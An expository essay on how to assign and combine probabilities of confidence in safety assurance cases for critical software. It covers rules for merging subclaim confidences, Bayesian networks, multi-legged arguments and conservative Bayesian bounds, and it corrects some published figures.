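Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguishes three ways of stating how likely a scenario is. If the situation repeats, the analyst can give a frequency. If it happens once, like a mission to Mars, the analyst gives a probability. If it could repeat but nobody knows the frequency, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible frequency, which Kaplan calls "probability of frequency". Flight software usually needs this last format. The earlier example of a 1% chance that a whole fleet shares a design fault used it.

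In 1990 George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, defended subjective probability in the journal *Science* as the right framework for assessing rare accidents, because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with statistical data. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, writes the probability of an event A as P(A | K) to show that it depends on K, the assessor's background knowledge. This dependence matters in a case Kaplan and Garrick mention, in which somebody in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

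Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, put the same idea into formal logic. In logic, a model is a full description of the things a claim refers to and the properties they have. Given the model for a particular system, anyone could check whether "every hazard is sufficiently mitigated" is true. Engineers rarely have it, because a program can have an astronomical number of states. Nešić and colleagues therefore treat the model M as partly unknown and define belief in a claim q as

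P(M satisfies q | M satisfies A and E),

where A is the recorded context and E is the evidence. The models that satisfy A correspond to Bloomfield and Rushby's scenarios. Since the formula conditions on the evidence explicitly, it leaves no room for the confusion between 0.75, 0.86 and 0.9.

In practice, Nešić and colleagues calculate a lower limit on confidence by counting only the cases where every premise and every step of the argument holds. They assume that the claim is very unlikely to be true in other cases. That seems doubtful, since a program can be free of unreachable code even if the search for it was worthless. Their limit is still valid, but it may be far below a reasonable assessor's confidence.

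### Probability inside a claim and about a claim

An assessor who is 95% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10^-3 is using two probabilities. The 10^-3 is an upper bound on how often the system fails on demand, and the 95% is the assessor's confidence in that bound. Bloomfield and Rushby call reasoning about the number in the claim internal, and reasoning about belief in the claim external.

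Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that engineers have long neglected external uncertainty, which is doubt about the claim itself. One of the three remembered struggling, thirty years earlier, to persuade some software experts that programs had a reliability at all. By 2007 most engineers accepted a figure such as 10^-3 for software, but they seldom said how sure they were of it. That confidence can change independently of the figure. For example, further analysis of a finished program may raise it from 80% to 95% while the program and the claim stay the same.

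An assessor can be highly confident that a system's pfd is below a bound even when the expected pfd is above it. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the pfd is 10^-4 and assigns the other 5% to a pfd of 10^-1. They are then 95% confident that the pfd is below 10^-3. But their probability that the system fails on the next demand is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.005, which is five times the bound.

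Bloomfield and colleagues get a similar result when they represent an assessor's beliefs about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a smooth curve. They fix the most likely pfd at 0.003 and widen the spread around it. Once the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 0.01 drops under about 67%, the average pfd is above 0.01.

A claim can also include the confidence, as in "there is 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10^-3". Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a further probability to such a claim would be redundant. However, if the 95% comes from a statistical test, it holds only if the test equipment judged the answers correctly, which the assessor may doubt. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) had put doubts about the test procedure in a separate branch of the assurance case, which seems the better approach.

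### Scenarios nobody has listed

A probability applies to a specified event. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of someone who knows the probability that an electrical system will fail but has no overview of the fires and accidents it could cause. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, similarly objected that any list of scenarios is finite and said they were worried about the scenarios missing from it.

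Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the list of scenarios is always incomplete, but did not think this was a reason to reject nuclear reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. This argument is less convincing if one option is much newer than the others, since people have probably overlooked more about it.

They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it. There is always at least one piece of evidence to use: nothing in this category has happened yet, because if it had, it would be on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly add a claim about "other doubts" to one of their assurance cases because they are not sure they have found every doubt.

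This catch-all makes the probabilities add up to 100% but limits what an assessor can conclude. Suppose the fourth concern in the earlier example is "some other kind of unreachable code". Confidence can't rise above 86% until the engineers find evidence about these other kinds, however thoroughly they search for the three listed ones.

The probability assigned to unimagined faults is also hard to update, because nobody can say how likely the program would be to handle 1,000 demands without failure if it had such a fault. An assessor who cautiously assumes that the fault would very rarely cause a failure learns almost nothing from the failure-free record.

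When the target is very strict, even an improbable catch-all scenario can dominate the expected failure rate. If an assessor gives this scenario a probability of one in a thousand and thinks the system would fail at 10^-5 per hour under it, the scenario adds 10^-8 per hour to the expected rate. That is ten times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure.

A test by Nešić and colleagues shows how much confidence in safety can depend on whether the hazard list is complete. In an assurance case with 20 hazards, the lower limit on belief that the system was acceptably safe was 0.56. The limit fell to 0.063 when they cut their belief that a review could establish the list's completeness from 0.9 to 0.1. They chose the values 0.9 and 0.1 by hand.

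A rough probability for the catch-all scenario is better than none, because leaving it out amounts to giving every unlisted scenario a probability of zero. The most useful evidence for that probability would be a record of how often earlier lists for similar systems missed something important.

### Two assessors with different numbers

Another objection is that confidence seems to depend on the assessor. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two beings with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Kaplan later argued that evidence, not personality or opinion, determines the probabilities through Bayes' theorem. On this view, two assessors who disagree must know different things, like the man in Los Angeles and someone who knew about the snake, and can resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know.

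This works for some disagreements, but Bayes' theorem only turns a prior into a posterior. Two assessors who start at 60% and 10% and accept the same clean search report end at 86% and 31%. Enough evidence would usually bring them together, but such evidence is scarce for the claims at issue here.

Jaynes's principle works best when the possibilities are symmetrical, like the coupons in a well-mixed basket, but the ways a program might be faulty are not. One assessor might list four concerns and another might divide the same concerns into forty, so they would reach different answers if they gave every item equal weight.

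In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, 12 experts judged a safety function's probability of failure on demand (pfd) in four rounds. They first heard a 20-minute presentation and could then ask for more information individually. Next, everyone saw all the information that anyone had received, and finally they could discuss their judgments. The experts still seemed to fall into two groups. Three doubters gave the system a very high failure rate, while the others were about 90% confident that its pfd was below 0.01. The experiment does not show which group was right.

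Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer assessors to reach a consensus by rational methods, and Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, calls peer review essential to the process. Both can expose mistakes. But if a panel splits as this one did, the average of its answers may be a number that no member believes, and reporting both views would be more informative.

Assessors can compare their probabilities scenario by scenario. If one gives 30% to unused code in the purchased library and the other gives it 1%, they know what to inspect next. Comparing only their overall impressions of the program would not show them where to start.

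### Background knowledge that is false

The possibility space leaves out every scenario that contradicts the background knowledge. If some of that knowledge is false, the actual scenario may be missing from the space. Bayes' rule can't add it, because the rule multiplies the prior probability by another number, and a prior of zero stays zero. For example, an assessor who took the requirements for the A320's landing software as given would have left out a landing like the one at Warsaw. No amount of evidence that the software met those requirements would have revealed the omission.

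This problem is easy to create by accident. In one of Nešić and colleagues' examples, a note in the assurance case reads "identified hazards are H1 and H2". They translate it into a formula in which every hazard is either H1 or H2. The formula omits the word "identified" and so rules out a third hazard. In their 20-hazard test, they instead treat the completeness of the list as a claim that needs evidence, so doubt about it lowers the result.

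Bloomfield and Rushby likewise have assessors or other experts estimate the probability that each assumption is true. They also give a formula for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk without the argument).

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in an argument that a function fails at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, and expects a rate of 10^-5 per hour if the argument is wrong. Averaged over both cases, the expected rate is about 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the 10^-9 target. The assessor would need to be 99.99% confident in the argument just to reduce the second case's contribution to 10^-9 per hour.

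Assessors can't do this for every assumption, because each estimate rests on further assumptions. Writing the result as P(A | K), where K is the background knowledge, at least encourages them to record which assumptions they stopped at. Aven recommends judging the strength of that knowledge separately from the probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby guard against false assumptions mainly by having people look for them first. They assess confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and answered the known objections to it. This is sensible, because a reviewer who finds a false assumption can get it corrected, while a probability only allows for the error. But the confidence they calculate depends on that review, and it omits the chance that the reviewers missed something unless the assessor adds it.

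## From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

Once reviewers have accepted an argument, the assessor still has to derive confidence in the top claim from confidence in each piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the evidence and work up one step at a time, calculating confidence in each parent claim from confidence in its subclaims and its sideclaim. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right calculation is hard because the diagram of an assurance case doesn't show how the subclaims depend on each other. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists this dependence among the issues in quantifying confidence in such an argument.

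### From evidence to a first claim

Evidence supports a claim in two stages. The first establishes a measured claim about what the engineers observed, for example that their tests exercised a specified share of the code. The second establishes a useful claim about what that observation means for the system, for example that the program contains no unreachable code. The measured claim is usually close to certain, so the assessor mainly has to estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured one, P(useful claim | measured claim).

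It is easy to confuse confidence in the parts with confidence in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of planes that returned from combat, and 1.11 in their engines. The counts left out planes that had been shot down, so the higher number for fuselages did not show that they needed more armor. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armor where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

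A high probability for the useful claim doesn't show that the evidence contributed much, since the assessor may have been confident already. Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995), in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, imagine a type of bug that affects 3% of software modules. An inspection raises an alarm in 87% of the modules that have the bug and in 1% of those that don't. If a module passes, the probability that it is free of the bug is 99.6%, but it was already 97% before the inspection.

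To measure what the evidence itself contributes, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a formula that I. J. Good developed from his codebreaking work during the war:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim. For the claim that a module is free of the bug, a clean inspection gives 0.99 / 0.13, or about 7.6, which raises the odds from 32 to 1 to about 246 to 1. An alarm is much stronger evidence that the bug is present, with a ratio of 0.87 / 0.01 = 87. Yet a module that sets off the alarm has the bug with a probability of only 73%, because the bug was so unlikely to begin with.

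Good's measure also uses judgments that are easier to make. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, points out that it seems easier to estimate how likely a test result would be if a claim were true than to estimate how likely the claim is given the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby use measures like Good's to decide whether evidence is strong enough to include. They then carry P(C | E), which still depends on the assessor's prior confidence, up the argument. They multiply it by confidence in the sideclaim, for example that the engineers measured test coverage on the machine code that will run, not the source code. They can also apply a discount if the reasoning in a step is uncertain. If confidence in a subclaim is 0.8, the discount for the reasoning is 0.95 and confidence in the sideclaim is 0.9, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.684.

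### Seven answers from the same three numbers

Suppose a claim has three subclaims, and the assessor's confidence in them is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby list seven ways to combine these numbers, leaving the sideclaim aside.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | The claim needs every subclaim, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
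| Product of confidences | The claim needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | The claim needs every subclaim, and each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Average | Each subclaim covers an equal part of the concerns | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Each subclaim covers a part of a different size | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
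| Maximum | One subclaim covers everything the others cover | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | The subclaims support the claim in different, independent ways | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

Doubt is 150 times greater in the first row (0.45) than in the last (0.003). An assessor who picks the wrong row can therefore make a much larger mistake than one who misjudges a subclaim by a few percentage points.

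### When the claim needs every subclaim

A reactor shuts down safely only if the sensors detect the problem, the software reacts and the control rods drop. With these as the three subclaims, the shutdown claim can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the three doubts, 0.45, so confidence in the shutdown claim is at least 0.55. This limit, called a Fréchet bound, holds however the subclaims depend on each other. Confidence is exactly 0.55 if no two subclaims can be false together.

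If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the whole claim is the product of the confidences in the subclaims, 0.612. The doubts partly overlap in this case, because two subclaims will sometimes be false together. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, confidence rises to 0.8. It can't be higher, because the whole claim is true only if every subclaim is, and confidence in the weakest subclaim is 0.8.

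The conditional chain does not assume independence. The assessor might be 0.9 confident in the sensors, 0.89 confident in the software given that the sensors work, and 0.95 confident in the rods given that both work. The product of these is exactly the assessor's confidence that all three work, which rounds to 0.761. But the assessor has to estimate the conditional probabilities, and few engineers have data on how often the rods drop when everything else has worked.

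In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby offered the sum of doubts and the product as general methods. They now recommend these methods only for special cases, because confidence falls so quickly in a large argument. Suppose every claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim, and the assessor is 99% confident in each item at the bottom. The product gives 96% confidence one level up, 85% after two levels, 53% after three and less than 8% after four. By the fourth level, the sum of doubts gives zero confidence. Barrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that three weak subclaims are enough to reduce it to zero.

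An argument of this shape has 256 items at the bottom. If the claim needs all of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, then a final confidence of about 8% is correct. An assessor who finds that too low has to explain which of those conditions fails.

One explanation, from Bloomfield and Rushby, is that breaking a large step into smaller ones can make each step much more certain. At its three strictest levels, the aviation standard DO-178C requires a layer of detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code. This layer adds evidence that could be wrong, but engineers can check the code far more reliably against detailed requirements than against general ones. The doubts at the bottom of the argument should then be smaller than 1%, which is a good reason to revise the inputs but not to replace the rule.

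### When the subclaims back each other up

Engineers often collect more evidence because what they have isn't convincing enough. They might test a program for unreachable code and then use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessor is 95% confident from testing that the program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. If the methods are independent, static analysis should remove 90% of the doubt that testing left. Doubt then falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

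If static analysis can only rule out problems that testing has already ruled out, it adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%. The maximum rule describes this case. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the rule except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence. The limit matters more when the evidence is weak. Two subclaims at 49% each could give a combined confidence anywhere from 49% to 98%, and the product of doubts gives 74%.

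The benefit of using different kinds of evidence follows from the rules of probability. If E1 is the first piece of evidence and E2 the second, then

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1).

The left side is how much the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. After a long clean test run, another clean run is almost certain, so P(E2 | E1) is close to 1 and the increase is small. A clean static analysis is harder to predict from the tests alone, and it raises confidence more if we would expect it only when the claim is true.

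Multiplying the doubts can give the wrong answer even when the evidence is independent. The 95% and the 90% each include the confidence the assessor had before seeing any evidence, so combining them this way counts that confidence twice. Bayes' rule corrects for this. In odds, 95% is 19 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. If the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the combined odds are 19 × 9 divided by the starting odds.

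An assessor who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends up at 99.4%. One who started at 80% ends up at 97.7%. One who started at 90% ends up at only 95%, because the static analysis did not change that assessor's confidence. The product of doubts gives all three 99.5%.

### When each subclaim covers its own part

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when each subclaim covers a separate part of the risk. In their example of a system with two hazards, they assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. If the assessor is 99% confident that the division is complete and has no overlaps, multiplying the average by 0.99 gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

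The weights in the table above are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Bloomfield and Rushby write out this calculation with the last two confidences in the wrong order, which would give 0.86 instead of the 0.865 they report.

The average is correct if only one of the parts will matter. For example, if the next emergency will be exactly one of the three kinds, with those probabilities, 90.5% is the assessor's confidence that the system will handle it. But a safety claim is usually that the system handles all the hazards. That claim is false if any of the three subclaims is false, so if they are independent, confidence in it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%.

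Bloomfield and Rushby make this substitution themselves in an argument that some software is correct. They average 97% confidence that the software passed its tests, 99% that its specification is correct and 92% that the test equipment judges answers correctly, and report 96%. But the argument needs all three claims to be true, and the product of the three confidences is 88%. The software could still be correct if one of these claims were false, but averaging does not measure the chance of that.

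### What a false sideclaim would cost

The sideclaim rule causes trouble in the example with testing and static analysis, where the sideclaim is that the two methods are different and independent enough. If the assessor is 90% confident in this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 0.9 to get about 89.5%, and conclude that diverse evidence adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so by this rule the engineers would have done better not to run the static analysis. Static analysis would raise overall confidence only if confidence in the sideclaim were above about 95.5%.

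The law of total probability gives the full calculation:

P(claim) = P(claim | sideclaim true) × P(sideclaim true) + P(claim | sideclaim false) × P(sideclaim false).

Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim gives only the first term, so it assumes the claim is false whenever the sideclaim is false. But if the two methods turn out to overlap, the engineers still have their test results, so at worst static analysis added nothing and confidence returns to 95%. The total is then 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905, or about 99%.

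Multiplication makes more sense when the argument fails without the sideclaim. If the engineers measured coverage on the wrong version of the code, their result may be very weak evidence about the program that will run. Even then, the product is only a lower limit, like the one Nešić and colleagues calculate. To get an estimate, an assessor has to judge how confident they would be if the sideclaim were false.

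*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that includes this question. When a parent claim needs several supporting claims, the engineer gives each supporting claim a "link weight", which is how far belief in the parent drops if only that supporting claim is false. The engineer also states the "leakage", the probability that the parent is false even if all the supporting claims are true. In the example here, the link weight for independence would be about 4.5 percentage points, the difference between 99.5% and 95%.

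### Dependence that needs a network

Simple rules for combining confidence stop working when one mistake can affect several parts of an argument. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence with a node for each uncertain fact, arrows between facts that bear on each other, and a table of probabilities for each node. A missing arrow means that two facts are independent once certain others are known.

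Delic and colleagues proposed such networks for software safety cases in 1995. They wanted others to be able to check an expert's reasoning, and quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint that engineering judgment "means they are just going to make up numbers".

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network for an argument from testing. Engineers use the same specification to write the software and to derive the oracle, which checks whether each test answer is right. A mistake in the specification can therefore both cause an error in the software and keep the oracle from detecting it.

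The assessor in their example is 99% confident that the specification is correct. If it is, the software has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle has a 95% chance. If it isn't, these chances fall to 50% and 2%. The last table gives the probability that the software passes its tests.

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct software | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect software | 5% | 30% |

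Incorrect software has about a 14% chance of passing. The probability that the specification is correct but the software is wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%, and such software passes with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 6.25%. The probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, and the software then passes with a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.3, or 29.5%. The 14% is the average of these two pass probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs.

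If the assessor had treated mistakes in the software and the oracle as independent, the answer would have been 6.5%. The probability that the oracle is bad is about 6% overall, but 36% when the software is incorrect. A network that only copied the structure of the written argument would omit this dependence, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want people to build the network by hand.

However, they report a 33% chance that incorrect software passes, while their tables imply 14%. Several of their other results also differ from what the tables imply.

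| | As published | Recalculated from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 14.05% |
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 97.26% |
| Software is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.78% |
| Software is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 67.8% |

The same tables and results appeared in Rushby's 2015 paper. The network reproduces all four published results if the 30% in the table is changed to six sevenths (about 86%) and an extra node is included for how testable the specification is. Someone may have entered 30 and 5 in a column that the software then rescaled to add up to 1, but this is a guess.

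After the correction, a pass multiplies the odds that the software is correct, in Good's terms, by about 7, rather than the 3 implied by the published figures. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the test is rather weak evidence and that engineers should first check whether the specification is testable. This advice still holds, because the check lowers the chance that incorrect software passes from 14% to about 7.6%, compared with the fall from 33% to 13% that they report.

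Bloomfield and Rushby say that they plucked the input probabilities "from the air" and that the relationships matter more than the values. That is fair for an illustration. But the wrong results for a network with only a few nodes stayed in print for ten years, and a real safety case would have far more nodes. The published tables do allow others to find the mistake.

### Two arguments for one claim

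Some safety standards have recommended a multi-legged argument, in which two or more separate lines of evidence support the same claim. The idea comes from backup systems, where a second channel can take over if the first fails. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines whether arguments work the same way.

In Littlewood and Wright's model, one leg of the argument is testing that produced no failures, and the other is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10^-3. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle, which decides whether each test passed. The assessor may think that these mistakes tend to occur together. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that a wrong oracle passes every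 test and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

In one example, the assessor is 80% confident in the specification and 80% in the oracle, and thinks that if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and 4,602 clean tests alone leave 7.4%. Together they leave 6.2%, which is only a little better than testing alone. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.9%.

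Most of that gap comes from counting prior confidence twice. The assessor had about 21% doubt before seeing any evidence, and if the legs were independent given whether the claim is true, the combined doubt would be 4.2% by Bayes' rule. Dependence between the legs accounts for the remaining two percentage points.

Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and both together leave 4.5%. They again describe the doubts about the specification and the oracle as positively associated. But their probabilities make the oracle more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%), which seems implausible. If the association is equally strong but positive, their formulas give a combined doubt of about 9%, so the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds.

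### Good news that lowers confidence

A second leg can also lower confidence in a claim, and for a better reason than under the sideclaim rule. Bloomfield and Rushby retell Good's example of how apparent support can count against a claim. Suppose you live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. You pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. Black ravens are about ten times as common in the second world, so the bird is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, even though it seems to support it. If you started at 50%, your confidence in the claim should fall to about 9%.

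Passing tests can also lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's cases, the assessor starts out 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 10^-3. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor had expected a system built to a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 demands on average. That rate would satisfy the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures during the test. Since there were none, the assessor suspects that the oracle missed them, and the assessor's probability that the oracle is bad rises from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also believes that a bad oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification probably fails often.

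In another case, the assessor starts with 80% confidence. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. But the two together raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

This happens because the assessor expects fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification to pass verification, and assumes that every system will pass if the specification is wrong. The second assumption was meant to be cautious, but it means that a pass is evidence that the specification is wrong.

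Littlewood and Wright used a computer to search for cases like these, and some of the beliefs are strange. For example, the assessor in the last case is 99.97% sure that the specification is correct but expects almost every system built to it to contain a fault. They leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce such a drop in confidence. Still, the cases show that more supporting evidence does not always increase confidence.

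Clean tests can't lower confidence that the system never fails (a pfd of exactly zero), because in this model a perfect system passes every test, whether or not the oracle is correct. Similarly, 1,000 clean demands could only raise confidence in the earlier example of a program with one suspected fault. Clean tests also can't lower confidence that the system is perfect if it has already passed verification.

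## Assuming the worst that stated beliefs allow

The calculations so far need more probabilities than most assessors can defend. For example, updating on a run of demands without failure requires a full prior, a probability for every value that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) might have. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, applies Bayes' rule to every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

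Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give a reason for asking experts to state so few beliefs. People tend to judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and almost never learns the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a good one. Such an expert might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the pfd is below 10^-4", but probably not a full probability distribution for the pfd.

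### A bound from one belief

The method formalises a shortcut that assessors seem to have taken at Sizewell B. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, the reasoning was roughly that because the assessors were reasonably confident that the pfd was better than 10^-4, they could treat a claim of only 10^-3 as true. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when this step is justified.

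Suppose an assessor has confidence pL that the pfd is at most qL, and is sure that it is no worse than qH even if that belief is wrong. The least favourable prior puts probability pL exactly at qL and the rest exactly at qH. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

This has the same form as Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for the risk when an argument may be wrong. An assessor who can't rule anything out must set qH to 1. To treat 10^-3 as the chance of failure, that assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 10^-4, which is much more than "reasonably confident".

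Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use a less extreme qH. They take 99% confidence in a pfd of 10^-9 and assume that the pfd is at most 10^-3 otherwise. The bound is still about 10^-5, ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming 10^-12 with the same confidence would hardly lower the bound.

Engineers would do better to reduce the doubt or limit the damage if the claim is wrong. One way to limit the damage is to argue for a fallback claim. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that if the 10^-9 claim is wrong, the pfd is still at most 10^-6, perhaps because of a separate backup. The bound then drops from 10^-5 to about 10^-6.

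### What a clean record adds

When the assessor updates on demands the system has handled without failing, it would be a mistake to leave the bad alternative at qH. That prior can produce the most optimistic conclusion, even though it looks the most cautious. If qH is 1, a single success rules out the bad alternative completely, and the assessor becomes certain of the original claim.

After n demands without a failure, the least favourable alternative is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of roughly 1/n, so it falls as the record grows. A system with a pfd of 10/n would almost certainly have failed by then, so the assessor can nearly dismiss that possibility. A pfd of 0.1/n remains quite believable but does little harm. A pfd of 1/n is both believable and harmful, because a system with that pfd passes n demands about 37% of the time.

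Bishop and colleagues proved in their 2011 paper that two points are still enough to describe the worst prior. The table gives some of their results for an assessor who starts out believing that the pfd is below 0.0005 but can't rule out any higher value.

| Clean demands | Bound with 90% initial confidence | Bound with 95% | Bound with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
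| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The first few failure-free demands help most, because they rule out systems that fail nearly every time. Stricter targets take more demands to reach. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10^-5 and wants the chance of failure on the next demand to be at most 10^-4. They say this takes 1,000 failure-free demands.

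After 1,000 demands, the worst alternative is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.00109, and the probability of that alternative has fallen from 20% to 7.8%. It contributes about 8.5 × 10^-5 to the chance of failure, and the claimed pfd contributes another 0.9 × 10^-5. The total, 9.4 × 10^-5, is the upper bound on the chance of failure and is slightly below 10^-4. The bound falls to 10^-4 after about 940 demands.

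However long the record gets, the bound never falls below qL. The assessor said only that the pfd is probably no higher than qL, so the worst prior puts all of that belief at qL. Most experts would eventually conclude from a perfect record that the pfd is much lower, but they need to state another belief to justify this.

### Belief that there is no fault

Fault-freeness, which some authors call perfection, means that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. A system with a spelling mistake on a maintenance screen can still be fault-free in this sense. A fault-free system has a pfd of exactly zero, so an assessor who is 90% confident in fault-freeness is at least 90% confident that the system will never fail in this way.

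Confidence that a system has no faults helps a great deal when the system has a long life. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare a reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in 30 years with a fleet of airliners that makes 3.6 million flights and a car model that makes three billion trips. With a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, the reactor system has a 94% chance of completing its life without a failure. The airliners would have only a 70% chance even with a failure probability of 10^-7 per flight, and the cars would have a 5% chance with 10^-9 per trip. If we are 90% confident that a system has no faults, its chance of never failing is at least 90% in all three cases.

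It doesn't show how the system would behave if the assessor were wrong. Bertolino and Strigini mention that the first delivered version of the Space Shuttle's software had a bug with more than a 1% chance of causing an error at start-up. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. Testing is therefore still worthwhile even when it can't go on long enough to confirm the target.

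Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two kinds of evidence. Let P be the initial probability of fault-freeness, and suppose that a faulty system has a pfd of q. After n clean demands, the chance of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

If q were large, the run would probably not have been clean, and if q is tiny, the next m demands will probably be free of failures too. The probability of no failure in those m demands is therefore lowest for some q in between, and Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading belief over many values of q can't lower it further.

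When m equals n, the lowest value is 2√P / (1 + √P). An assessor who starts with 95% confidence in fault-freeness can therefore be at least 98.7% confident that the system will survive as many demands again. Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, which included no belief in fault-freeness, gave only 50%. Without such a belief or any other limit on the pfd, the worst case is lower still, at zero, because the system might be very unreliable and have survived so far by luck.

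The same formula shows how the result changes when the assessor looks further ahead.

| Initial confidence in fault-freeness | Chance of surviving a tenth as many demands again | Chance of surviving as many again | Chance of surviving ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Over a short period, the result depends mostly on the clean record, and even 50% confidence is useful. As the period gets longer, the result falls back towards the initial belief, so it matters much more whether that belief was well founded.

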